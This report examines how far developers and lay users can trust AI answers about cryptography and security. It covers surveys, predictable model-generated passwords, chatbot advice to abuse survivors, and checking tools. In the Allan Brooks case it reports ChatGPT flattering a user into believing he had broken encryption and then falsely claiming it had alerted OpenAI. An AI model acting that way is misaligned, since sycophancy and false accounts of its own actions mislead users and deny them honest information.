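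A one-sentence warning about certificates is easy to miss in a 600-word reply, and each general caution around it takes time to read. A long reply can also look more thorough than a short one, even if the extra paragraphs don't cover the flaw. None of these experiments varied the length of an answer or how it expressed doubt, so they cannot show how strongly either affects a developer's judgement.

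A link to a source can make an answer faster to check. If a model links to the sentence in NIST's specification that forbids repeated nonces, the clinic's developer can compare the rule with his code in a few minutes. A link to the whole specification saves him much less time. If he treats the mere presence of a link as evidence, he may be more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Developers who use coding agents

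We found no comparable experiment with coding agents such as Claude Code. These agents use newer models than the experiments did, and GPT-5.5's lower rate of misuse in Java suggests that developers may now receive fewer wrong answers. But developers also see less of the work when they use an agent, because it can change 20 files after a single request, without the developer copying in any of the code as they would from a chat window.

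*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes who uses agents and why. Of the respondents, 50.5% used agents daily, and the median respondent had a year's experience with them. Many worked where a mistake could have serious consequences, as 49.3% handled sensitive data and 32.0% worked on safety-critical systems.

These developers' most common reason for using agents was to finish faster (80.3%). More than half (54.2%) used them to explore unfamiliar code or technologies, where a developer's own checks find the least. And 50.2% hoped that agents would make their work less mentally demanding. Developers who want to save time and mental effort have a further reason not to review an agent's work.

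### What developers say about trust

In Stack Overflow's 2025 annual developer survey, 33% of respondents said they trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code, down from 43% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. Over the same period, the share of respondents using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84% (Stack Overflow, 2025). Trust may have fallen partly because developers were using the tools more.

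Libnanews' *Developers* says that almost half of the respondents to the survey published in October 2026 trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and that 6.6% trust it for important decisions. Because this survey reports trust differently, these figures cannot be compared directly with the 33% and do not show whether trust has recovered. The survey had 30,903 valid responses, all from volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that they may not represent developers in general, since people who often visit Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. The question about using AI and the definition of a professional developer have also changed.

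Developers' scepticism protects a program only if it leads somebody to find the errors. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, calls this scepticism "a critical safeguard" in TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, but a survey by Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, suggests that it often doesn't lead anyone to find errors. The Japanese news site @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports that 96% of the more than 1,100 developers surveyed did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it to the project's history.

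Some developers are also becoming more willing to let AI do the checking. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked developers which tasks they would leave to AI. According to a second Japanese article, @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」*, the share willing to leave code review entirely to AI rose from 33% in 2025 to 43% in 2026. For writing a program's main logic, the share rose from 18% to 50%.

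| Survey | Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2025 | I trust the accuracy of AI-generated code | 33% |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | I trust AI when I can verify its work | almost half |
| Stack Overflow, 2026 | I trust AI for important decisions | 6.6% |
| Sonar, January 2026 | I don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly | 96% |
| Sonar, January 2026 | I always check it before committing it | 48% |
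| JetBrains, 2026 | I would leave code review entirely to AI | 43% |

(The statements paraphrase the survey items.)

Sonar benefits if companies worry about unchecked code, and "always" is a demanding standard. A developer who checks the encryption but not a colour change on a web page would have to answer no, even though that is a sensible use of time. The 48% is also self-reported. The professionals in Mousavi's study knew that somebody would assess the security of their code, but only two of the 44 raised security with Copilot unprompted.

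The condition "when I can verify its work" is also a problem because developers can believe they have verified more than they have. The clinic's developer would probably agree with the survey statement, and he would say he had verified the encryption, since his test decrypted every record correctly. The participant who tested the signing function would say the same of that code. The survey would record both as careful users, although they relied on the model for everything their tests could not show.

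Developers' wish for sources fits the cost-benefit account better. @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* reports that 78.7% of respondents to the 2026 Stack Overflow survey called it important or very important that AI answers name their sources. They may want to check the sources or only to feel reassured, and the figure does not show how many open them.

### Experience and the skill to check

Developers with less experience think more highly of AI's work. In JetBrains' 2026 survey of 28,945 developers, summarized in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* by the Chinese news site IT之家, 60% of those with one or two years' experience rated AI's solutions as better than their own, compared with 47% of those with at least 16 years. The beginners may well be right, since their own solutions are probably weaker. But code that is better than a beginner's can still be insecure, and a beginner is less likely to notice.

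Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that early-career and mid-career developers may turn to AI first, while experienced developers still start with the technical documentation. Only 1% use AI alone, and 58% combine it with documentation. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but developers who consult documentation for some questions may not do so for others, such as a question about encryption.

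The habit matters because developers also learn what to check by looking things up. In Perry's file task, the people who answered securely either already knew the rule or came across it while searching the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that people with an assistant searched less. If so, they had less chance to learn the rule when they needed it.

In the JetBrains survey, 59% of regular AI users said they learn new technologies, frameworks or languages faster. This may be true of learning to produce working code, but they may not also be learning how a library fails. Self-reports are poor evidence for that, because people who have missed a rule don't know they missed it.

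The three experiments described here were too short to show whether using AI weakens developers' ability to check answers over time. Two lasted about two hours and the third lasted two weeks. In a better test, two groups would learn an encryption library, one with an assistant and one without, and then both would look for flaws in unfamiliar code without an assistant.

If the skill does weaken, the decline could reinforce itself. In the invented example, a check is worth $1,600 to an expert who finds 80% of errors. If his detection rate falls to 40% for lack of practice, the check is worth $800, and at 5% it is worth $100, less than the $150 it costs. He would then have good reason to stop checking, which would give him even less practice.

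## Users without technical training: passwords, personal security and supposed code-breaking

The clinic's owner has never written a program, so she has no test to run or documentation to consult. She can still ask a chatbot to create a password, help her if she thinks somebody is reading her messages, or assess an idea she has had. The answer will probably be fluent and specific whether or not it is good.

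### Passwords that only look random

The usual measure of how hard a password is to guess is its entropy, in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities, so a password picked at random from about a million (2²⁰) has 20 bits. An English keyboard can type 94 different characters, not counting the space. If a program picks 16 of them at random, each with the same chance, the password has

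16 × log₂ 94 ≈ 105 bits

and no attacker could try even a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

If some passwords are likelier than others, the calculation has to take that into account. With pᵢ for the probability of each possible password, there are two common measures:

Shannon entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

min-entropy = −log₂ (the largest pᵢ)

Shannon entropy is an average over all the possibilities. Min-entropy considers only the likeliest password, which is the one a sensible attacker tries first.

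A language model asked for a password normally writes it the way it writes everything else, by choosing likely tokens. In February 2026 the security firm Irregular published *Vibe Password Generation*, which tested three models by giving each the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times, always in a new conversation. The counts below come from its published lists. GPT-5.2 often suggested several passwords at once, so the counts include only the first password in each of its replies.

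| Model | Different passwords in 50 | Most common password | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 18 times | Every password starts with a letter, usually followed by 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | Twice | 20 begin with the same seven characters, `vQ7!mZ2` |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | Once | 41 begin with K or k |

The password Claude produced most often was `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, which made up 36% of the sample. At that rate, the min-entropy is −log₂ 0.36, or about 1.5 bits, and an attacker who tried only that password would get in more than a third of the time. With 50 trials, the true share could be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. Irregular tested Claude through Amazon's cloud service, without the instructions that Anthropic's own app adds, so the app may behave differently.

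Irregular estimates that Claude's passwords have 27 bits of entropy, against 98 for a random 16-character password drawn from the 70 characters it considered. Twenty-seven bits correspond to about 134 million possibilities, yet a single guess works a third of the time. One reason for this apparent mismatch is that an average can be high even when one password is very common. Irregular also measured the variety at each position separately and added the results, as if the characters were independent. In its list, all 18 passwords that begin `G7$kL9#mQ2&` also end in `xP4!w`, so the estimate of 27 bits is probably too high.

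A higher temperature helped very little. Irregular collected its first list at a temperature of 0.7, then collected ten more passwords from Claude at 1.0, the highest setting allowed. Four of the ten were already among the 30 different passwords in the first list, so an attacker who had saved that list would have broken into four of ten accounts protected by the new passwords.

Irregular could look at GPT-5.2's token probabilities directly. In one 20-character password, most characters were easier to guess than a coin toss, and the fifteenth had a 99.7% probability of being a 2. The whole password had about 20 bits of entropy, compared with more than 120 for a random password of the same length.

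Testing a million guesses is practical only in some situations, such as when thieves have copied a website's hashed passwords and the hash is a fast one. They can then test all million on their own computer in seconds. A login page that locks the account after ten wrong attempts would prevent this, but an attacker could still try the password Claude suggests most often.

Password-strength meters miss these weaknesses. Irregular tested one of Claude's passwords with several meters, including the one in the password manager KeePass, which estimated about 100 bits of entropy. Another, zxcvbn, estimated that cracking it would take centuries. These programs check a password's length and character types, and search it for dictionary words and familiar patterns. But entropy depends on how somebody chose the password, and a meter has only the password itself. It would give the same rating even if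 other people already knew the password.

The clinic's owner could notice the problem by asking for several passwords in separate conversations and comparing them, though she would need a reason to try. Gemini 3 Pro did warn users against using its password, but on the grounds that the password had passed through servers. A user who accepted that explanation might think a model running on her own computer would be safer, though its passwords could be just as predictable.

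A password manager's generator is safer than a language model because it draws on a source of randomness designed for the purpose, and it requires no judgement from the user. Coding agents can also use such a source by running a standard command, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually did when Irregular wrote "Please generate a password". When Irregular changed "generate" to "suggest", the model wrote the password itself. Agents also choose passwords without being asked, for example when they set up a database, so a developer may not know that the program contains one. Irregular searched GitHub for password fragments typical of Claude and Gemini and found dozens of matches, some in test code and setup instructions. It did not establish whether any of them protected a real service.

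### Advice for people whose partners may be watching them

A bad password has a simple replacement, but advice on personal security depends on who the attacker is. The standard advice assumes a stranger. Someone whose partner is spying on them faces an attacker who may know their passwords, pay for the phone and live in the same house.

In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots advise survivors of such abuse. They collected questions from earlier research interviews with survivors and from Reddit and Quora, then put them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots made for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Ruth, which the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends, is built on Claude, and Aimee is built on a GPT model.

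Two researchers judged the answers against technical documentation and guidance from support organisations. Two of the study's five authors have training in supporting survivors and work with them directly. GPT-4o answered 139 questions and the other three models answered 43 each, for a total of 268.

The researchers judged 86% of the answers faulty (the paper's introduction gives 81%). An answer counted as faulty if it was partly inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, so the figure includes many answers that were mostly right. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, at 54%, and Aimee the highest, at 74%. The two specialised chatbots did no better than the general ones, though comparisons with GPT-4o are rough because it answered more questions.

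"Unsafe" usually meant that a warning was missing. The table gives some of the recurring faults, with counts for all four chatbots together.

| Fault | Times | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| No warning against alerting the abuser before collecting evidence | 88 | The abuser may delete it |
| No warning that changes may provoke the abuser | 80 | Losing access can lead to worse abuse |
| No mention that spyware can survive a factory reset | 49 | The survivor may believe a phone is clean when it isn't |
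| Recommending a VPN against spyware, hijacked accounts or harassment | 21 | A VPN hides the user's network address and does nothing about these |
| Telling the survivor to change the passwords of shared accounts | 11 | The abuser may control the accounts |

Much of this advice is unsuited to the situation rather than wrong. A new password, for example, is the right response to a break-in by a stranger. Recommending a VPN is a clearer mistake. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* warns that models may reproduce product marketing instead of better evidence. That could explain the VPN advice, since VPN companies advertise heavily, but the study did not trace where the models learned it. On five occasions the chatbots also brought up GPS jammers, which are illegal in the United States, or apps that fake a phone's location.

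Earlier research gave models an easier task. In 2023 Chen and colleagues tested whether models would reject common misconceptions about security and privacy, and marked each answer as a yes or a no, according to Prakash and colleagues. Those questions stated the misconception for the model to judge. A survivor who asks how to stop an ex-partner breaking into her accounts has not mentioned VPNs, so if the model wrongly recommends one, it has introduced the mistake itself.

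The team then asked 114 survivors to rate 570 answers by how confident they would be about following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. The survivors gave the highest average confidence rating and the lowest difficulty rating to Aimee, whose answers the experts had most often judged unsafe. They did not rate the 22 answers that the experts considered faultless significantly higher than the rest. Twenty-two answers are too few to rule out a difference, and survivors could be confident that they can follow advice without believing it is correct. Still, the ratings provide no evidence that survivors could recognize the better answers.

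Participants did notice some dangers themselves. Fear of provoking the abuser came up 72 times in their comments. One participant, reading GPT-4o's suggestion to get a separate phone plan, pointed out that her spouse paid the bills and would want to know why. She could judge that suggestion because she knew her spouse, but she probably could not have known that spyware sometimes survives a factory reset. People without technical training can check the parts of an answer that concern their own lives, and a chatbot could make better use of this knowledge by asking about their circumstances before it recommends anything.

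Length made the advice harder to use. Ruth answered one question with 692 words, and 41 of the 71 comments that an answer was overwhelming were about Ruth. Adding every missing warning to every answer would make the problem worse.

Prakash and colleagues told GPT-4o and Claude in the prompt to put the user's safety first, so ordinary questions might have produced worse advice. But both models are old, answered without extended reasoning, and could not ask follow-up questions. The results are weak evidence of how often today's models leave out such warnings.

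### Allan Brooks and the code that ChatGPT said he had broken

Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, had used ChatGPT for emails and recipes since 2023. In May 2025 he asked it to explain the number pi. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on his behalf in a lawsuit against OpenAI, the conversation turned to his idea that numbers are not fixed but can "emerge" over time. ChatGPT called the idea revolutionary and named it chronoarithmics. It later told him the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private messages.

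The complaint contains one side's allegations, but it reproduces parts of the transcript. According to the complaint, Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, ChatGPT replied, "Not even remotely crazy." When he asked whether it was stuck in some kind of role play, it said no and listed his achievements, including "You've cracked 1024-bit keys." When he mentioned that his brother thought he was having a manic episode, it told him that his brother had not seen what Brooks saw.

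Fortune (2025) reports, citing the New York Times, that Brooks had no history of mental illness and was caught up in the belief for about three weeks. According to the complaint, he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days.

### Why fifty reality checks failed

Asking again was a reasonable strategy in itself. If each check had a 10% chance of exposing the mistake, independently of the others, the chance that 50 checks would all miss it would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the checks were not independent, because ChatGPT generates each reply from the conversation so far, and Brooks's conversation already contained the theory, its supposed successes and many earlier reassurances. A model that tends to agree with its user will probably continue such a conversation with another reassurance. OpenAI had withdrawn its most sycophantic version of GPT-4o at the end of April, before Brooks asked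 about pi, but that alone did not prevent this.

Events outside the chat did not correct Brooks either, because ChatGPT interpreted them as support for his theory. It encouraged him to warn the authorities, and when nobody answered, it told him that they were silent because his discoveries were so serious. It also said that a national security agency was probably watching him. A reply dismissing the theory would have counted against it, but people who ignored his email were unlikely to correct him once silence counted as support.

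He finally described the discoveries to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". That answer and others like it ended his belief in the discoveries. Gemini had only his description, while ChatGPT was continuing weeks of messages. This may have mattered more than the difference between the companies' models. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a later test at the City University of New York and King's College London in which Gemini was one of the chatbots that encouraged a simulated user's delusions.

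Gemini's answer was correct but contained no review of the mathematics. Almost every amateur claim to have broken standard encryption is false, so a chatbot that rejected all of them after reading one sentence would nearly always be right, though it would also reject the rare true one.

When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it first defended the theory and later admitted that it had reinforced a false story. He then asked it to report itself to OpenAI. It told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now" and that it had manually triggered an internal alert. Both claims were false, according to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who obtained and analysed the full transcript. Wilkins's Futurism article, *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT*, reports that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, began to doubt his own expertise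 as he read the conversation. Brooks had no such expertise with which to judge ChatGPT's claims about itself, and he could not see into OpenAI's systems.

### OpenAI's response

Brooks's case is one of seven that Tech Justice Law Project and another legal group filed against OpenAI on 6 November 2025. An OpenAI spokesperson called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said the company was reviewing the filings, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*. The spokesperson added that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognize signs of distress, calm the conversation and direct people to real-world help, and that it works with clinicians to improve this.

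OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure Santa Clara University discusses on its page about chatbot psychosis. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT made worse, since some would have had these symptoms anyway. Adler cautioned that AI companies tend to publish the analyses that make them look good.

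Outside tests suggest that ChatGPT has improved. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's replies to simulated users with delusions became much better between August and October 2025, and in the New York and London test, the newer ChatGPT model and Claude pushed back. But a supposed mathematical discovery, with formulas and working code, may be harder for a model to recognize as a delusion than the beliefs in these tests. The user may also be mentally well but mistaken, in which case training a model to spot distress would not help.

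### Who has to deal with the claims

Brooks emailed the NSA, NIST, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and two Canadian security bodies. ChatGPT helped him write the emails and advised him to add "independent security researcher" to his LinkedIn profile so that people would take him more seriously. An official who received one would have seen a well-written warning from somebody with a plausible title, and both used to suggest that the sender knew the subject.

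A chatbot can draft a mistaken warning about broken encryption in a minute, but an expert may need hours to find the error. Suppose an agency receives 500 claims of broken encryption in a year, one of them genuine. Checking them all at half an hour each would take 250 hours, but if the agency ignored them, it would miss the genuine one. A volunteer who maintains a free encryption library has the same problem with model-written vulnerability reports, and less time to check them.

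Rejecting every claim that involves a chatbot is no longer a sound way to save time, because the new quantum attack in Anthropic's November 2026 papers came from a version of Claude.

There is a much easier test for a claim like Brooks's. A 1,024-bit key is usually an RSA key, and breaking one means finding two secret primes from their product. That is hard, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. For example, someone who claims to have broken a tiny key with the product 3,127 only has to name 53 and 59, and anyone with a calculator can confirm that 53 × 59 = 3,127. A 1,024-bit product has about 309 digits, but a computer can do the multiplication in an instant.

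Someone other than the person claiming to have broken a code should choose the number used to test the claim. If the same program makes a key and then "cracks" it, it may have used primes that are easy to find, or kept a copy of the answer. ChatGPT ran simulations for Brooks and told him that they had worked and that his code would also work outside the chat. He could have tested this without understanding the theory, by asking a friend who programs to multiply two large secret primes and send him only the product. If his code had returned the right primes for several such numbers, his email to the NSA would have deserved attention. If it had failed, he would have had an answer that did not depend on a chatbot's opinion.

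This test works only for attacks that somebody can carry out today. Nobody could demonstrate Claude's quantum attack by breaking a key, so a panel of cryptographers had to read the work, and even they called their findings an initial assessment. Brooks's theory had not been through such a review when ChatGPT told him to alert the authorities. He had asked for peer review, and ChatGPT, while reassuring him about his brother, cited that request as a reason to believe that he was not deluded.

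## What outside checks catch and what they miss

One multiplication is enough to check a claim that someone has broken a 1,024-bit key. Advice on how to encrypt something has no such test, only partial checks that each catch some mistakes and miss others. The table lists these checks roughly in order of the skill they require and applies each to the clinic's code, which uses a fixed nonce.

| Check | What goes in | Who can use it | Does it find the fixed nonce? |
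|---|---|---|---|
| The package's page and publisher | The package's name | Anyone | No |
| Current documentation or the standard | The function's name | A programmer with time to read | Yes, if he compares the rule with his code |
| A library that chooses the nonce itself | The data to encrypt | A programmer writing or rewriting the code | It prevents the fault |
| Published test vectors | An implementation of an algorithm | A programmer who can write tests | No |
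| A static analyser | The source code | A programmer who can interpret alarms | Yes, if it has a rule for it |
| A second model | The source code and a question | Anyone, but someone has to judge the answer | Probably, perhaps among false alarms |
| Formal analysis | A mathematical description of the system | A specialist | Usually not |
| Expert review | The code, the design and time for questions | Anyone who can find and pay an expert | Almost certainly |

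### Package pages and documentation

The clinic's code uses the Python package `cryptography`. Its page on PyPI names the publisher, links to the source code and lists more than ten years of releases. A package that an attacker registered last month under an invented name would have a much shorter history. But attackers can copy a description and link to somebody else's source code, so it is safer to follow the link to PyPI from the project's own website. The clinic's owner could do this herself, but she would not learn how the developer used the package.

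The documentation would reveal the fault. The library's page on AES-GCM warns in capital letters never to reuse a nonce with the same key, and its example generates a random nonce. The word `hazmat` in the line that loads AES-GCM is a hint that the developer should check the documentation. It is short for hazardous materials, the library's name for the parts that are easy to misuse. The model supplied that line with the rest of the code, and it doesn't stop the program from running.

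Documentation can also be wrong. The pyaes documentation, for example, presents the library's unsafe default as ordinary usage. Dworkin's specification of GCM is more reliable but much harder to read. A developer who looks up one rule may stop there and miss the limit on how many random nonces can safely be used with one key.

### Libraries that choose the nonce

Some libraries remove the decision. In Tink, a cryptographic library from Google, encrypting a record looks like this:

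```python
ciphertext = aead.encrypt(record, b"")
```

The second value is for extra data that needs protection against tampering but not secrecy, and it is empty here. Tink generates the nonce and stores it with the ciphertext. The function doesn't accept a nonce as an argument, so a model using it couldn't reproduce the clinic's fault, even if it had seen many examples of it.

libsodium, a library that experts often recommend for the same reason, goes only part of the way. Its basic function for encrypting with a secret key still asks for a nonce, while its functions for encrypting a stream of messages manage nonces themselves. PyNaCl, which makes libsodium available in Python, generates a random nonce if the programmer leaves it out, but it also accepts one made of zeros.

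No interface prevents every mistake. A developer can still write the secret key into the program or forget to encrypt one of the tables. The choice is easiest to make before the clinic has any data, because switching later means decrypting every record and encrypting it again.

### Test vectors

A test vector is a set of inputs for an algorithm together with the correct output. Wycheproof, a public collection of test vectors that engineers at Google started, focuses on inputs that have exposed bugs in real libraries, such as slightly altered authentication tags that a faulty library accepts.

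Test vectors check whether the library computes AES-GCM correctly, and the clinic's library does. Each vector supplies its own nonce, so the tests never run the line where the program sets the nonce to zeros, and the clinic's code would pass them all. The vectors are far more useful when a model has written its own version of an algorithm, because that implementation may be wrong.

### Static analysers and a model that flagged everything

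A static analyser checks source code against a list of known mistakes without running the code. Users need little knowledge of cryptography to start one, but more to decide whether a warning is real.

These tools can miss a mistake written in an unexpected way. CryptoGuard, the analyser that Mousavi and colleagues used on GPT-4's programs, detects the weak cipher DES when it is written as `"DES"` but not as `"des"`, although Java treats the two alike. In *Beyond Static Tools*, Masood and Vargas Martin (2024) tested whether language models would do better by giving two sets of Java programs to three analysers and to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. One set had 144 programs with a cryptographic mistake and 37 without, and the other had 477 with and 498 without. The last row of the table, which is not from their study, shows how a program would score if it flagged every file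 without checking it.

| Reviewer | Mistakes found, of 144 | False alarms, of 37 | Mistakes found, of 477 | False alarms, of 498 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 141 | 37 | 477 | 498 |
| CryptoGuard | 120 | 19 | 437 | 27 |
| CogniCrypt 4.0.1 | 113 | 28 | 259 | 200 |
| Snyk Code | 93 | 30 | 477 | 498 |
| Flags everything | 144 | 37 | 477 | 498 |

GPT-4o-mini flagged every safe program in both sets. Masood and Vargas Martin rank it first on the smaller set, with 87.6% on a score that combines the share of mistakes found with the share of flags that were correct. A checker that flagged every program would score 88.6%. On the larger set, GPT-4o-mini did flag every program, so its verdicts contained no information about which ones were safe.

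Masood and Vargas Martin argue that in security a missed mistake matters more than a false alarm. That is often true of a single file, but an alarm on every file is no more useful to a developer than the same warning under every answer. They think the model raised false alarms because it tends to recommend good practice even when nothing is wrong, and then labels the program as faulty. When a program was faulty, the model's explanation may still have pointed to the right line, but a count of verdicts doesn't show whether it did.

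The model did find the mistake in all 29 programs that disguised one, for example by writing `"AES".replace("A", "D")` to produce DES, but it also flagged the one safe program in the set. Gemini 1.5 Flash found 23 of the 29.

### Giving the model a list and a second look

False alarms fell sharply when researchers told the model what to look for and made it review its own findings. *Exploring Automatic Cryptographic API Misuse Detection in the Era of LLMs* (2024) tested five models, and GPT-4 did best. The researchers submitted each program five times. In the review step, they gave the model the program again with its earlier answers and asked it to remove the false alarms. The table gives GPT-4's results on a set of short test programs and on code from real Apache projects, which contained 53 known mistakes.

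| Instructions to GPT-4 | Short programs: correct alarms | Short programs: false alarms | Real code: correct alarms | Real code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find any misuse | 83 | 89 | 47 | 28 |
| Find misuse of the listed types | 110 | 58 | 48 | 14 |
| Find any misuse, then review | 132 | 28 | 45 | 11 |
| Find the listed types, then review | 137 | 21 | 45 | 3 |

An alarm counted as false if it gave the wrong reason, which is why better instructions could raise the number of correct alarms so much on the short programs. Only asking a model "are you sure?" is a poor check, but here the model had the whole program and several of its own answers to compare.

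On the real code, the review step also discarded real findings. In one program, GPT-4 first reported a key written into the code and an old cipher, then withdrew both because a comment said they were there for compatibility. The researchers considered this reasonable, and in that project it was. But a comment is only a claim by the programmer or model that wrote the code, and a careless one could lead a reviewer to drop a real finding. GPT-4's accuracy also fell to 67% as programs grew to 20 kilobytes, although the GPT models found every mistake in programs of up to 5 kilobytes.

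The team then had GPT-4 scan popular open-source projects in Java and Python. They removed ten false alarms and reported the remaining 66 findings to the maintainers, who accepted 46, rejected 3 and had not replied about 17. (The paper's summary gives 63 discoveries, probably leaving out the three rejected ones.) Maintainers accepted 94% of the findings they answered, but only after people with years of experience in cryptographic programming had filtered the list. Including the ten removed alarms, at least one alarm in six was false.

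Finding a fault was also easier than getting it repaired. Of the 46 accepted findings, maintainers had fixed 6 and planned to fix 23. They left 11 alone because a change might break users' existing systems, and another 6 for the sake of speed. One of the 6 left alone for speed was in a well-known commercial VPN that uses a non-random initialization vector, a fault closely related to the one at the clinic.

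### An analyser and a model together

The clinic's program is in Python, which CryptoGuard cannot analyse. Python is harder to analyse in general, because a program may set a value in one function and use it in another, and an object's type may become clear only when the program runs. *CRYPTBARA*, by Cho, Yu and Woo, combines an analyser with a language model. The analyser finds each call to a cryptographic function and traces where its inputs come from. GPT-4o-mini then receives the code, this trace and 11 rules, and the system uses the majority result from five answers.

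One rule forbids a static initialization vector and gives a string of sixteen zeros as an example of misuse. The clinic's code has twelve zeros one line above the call to encrypt, so this tool would very probably catch the mistake. The first set in the table is a public benchmark. The second is code that the researchers collected from real projects, before and after security fixes.

| Tool | Benchmark: found, of 96 | Benchmark: false alarms, of 540 | Real code: found, of 26 | Real code: false alarms, of 21 |
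|---|---|---|---|---|
| LICMA (rules only) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cryptolation (rules only) | 56 | 0 | 18 | 7 |
| CRYPTBARA | 94 | 7 | 21 | 3 |

Most of the gain came from the rules. Given only the code, GPT-4o-mini found 70 of the 96 mistakes and raised one false alarm. Adding the trace without the rules lowered the number found to 65. Adding the rules without the trace raised it to 89, with seven false alarms, and using both found five more mistakes with no more false alarms. The clinic's developer doesn't know to ask about a nonce, and the rules supply that knowledge.

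The rules also limit the tool, and Cho and colleagues attribute all seven of its misses to patterns the rules didn't cover. Rules also go out of date. The tool's list gives 100,000 rounds of hashing as safe for turning a password into a key, but the guidance it cites now recommends 600,000 for the same method. One project fixed this problem after the team reported it, so the model had flagged a setting that its own rules listed as safe.

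The tool reported 172 possible mistakes in popular Python projects on GitHub. The team checked them by hand and sent 22 to the maintainers. By August 2025, maintainers had fixed 4, were discussing 11, and had decided not to fix 7 because the risk was low. These numbers don't show how many of the other 150 were real mistakes.

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more detailed prompts can make a model criticize correct code more often and explain its wrong verdicts persuasively. Giving the model a short list of specific faults to look for may work better than asking it to be thorough.

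### Two models that agree

A user without a tool to check the advice can still show it to a second model. If the second model's response contradicts the advice, the user has a reason to look further. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. In a set of answers from 71 models to questions with three wrong options, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A user who consults the two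 best models available may therefore get less independent opinions than he expects.

The following invented example shows the effect on 100 questions with four options each. Both models answer 80% correctly. In the first column, their errors are independent. In the second, they fail on many of the same questions, and when both fail, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
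|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 |
| Only one right | 32 | 16 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2% | 9% |

Agreement between models is still useful, because one in 11 of the answers they agree on is wrong, compared with one in five answers from a single model. But a user who assumes the models' errors are independent would expect only one in 50 agreed answers to be wrong.

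Asking more models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and counted their answers as votes. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the votes did not show which one.

Models made the same kind of shared error in the 2024 tests of cryptographic code. All five wrongly called Java's standard key generator insecure, and four wrongly called AES with a 128-bit key weak. A developer who checked one model's warning with another would have had it confirmed. Two models may also both accept flawed code if they learned from the same flawed public code, which is more dangerous than a false alarm. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks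 a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

Code review is more open-ended than a multiple-choice question, and a second review can find something new even if the same model writes it. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 52.2% of all the findings from two reviews by the same model appeared in both. Those that appeared in only one may be real faults or false alarms, and the user has to work out which.

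*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the reviewer should compare the code with a written specification rather than with its own idea of good code. The paper acknowledges that its experiments are contrived, but its reasoning applies to the clinic. Asking "Is this code secure?" can lead the second model to repeat the first one's assumptions, whereas "Does this code ever use the same nonce twice with one key, as NIST forbids?" has a definite answer that a person can check against a single line. But a developer who knows enough to write that question would have little need for the second model.

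### Formal analysis

Formal analysis can rule out whole classes of attack instead of searching for known mistakes. A specialist uses a precise language to describe a protocol, what must stay secret, and what the attacker can do. A program such as ProVerif or Tamarin then looks for any sequence of messages that breaks the protocol, or proves that none exists under that description.

The proof covers only what the description contains. In the earlier Diffie-Hellman key exchange example, the phone sends 17 and the website sends 10. Suppose an attacker can replace these messages as well as listen to them. She picks the secret number 2 and sends 5² mod 23 = 2 to both sides in place of the real values.

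| | Their calculation | The attacker's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 2⁷ mod 23 = 13 | 17² mod 23 = 13 |
| Website | 2³ mod 23 = 8 | 10² mod 23 = 8 |

The attacker now shares one key with the phone and another with the website, so she can read every message and pass it on. If the description lets her replace messages, the tool will find this attack. If it only lets her listen, the tool will report that the key stays secret, which is correct under that description but not on the internet, where attackers can replace messages.

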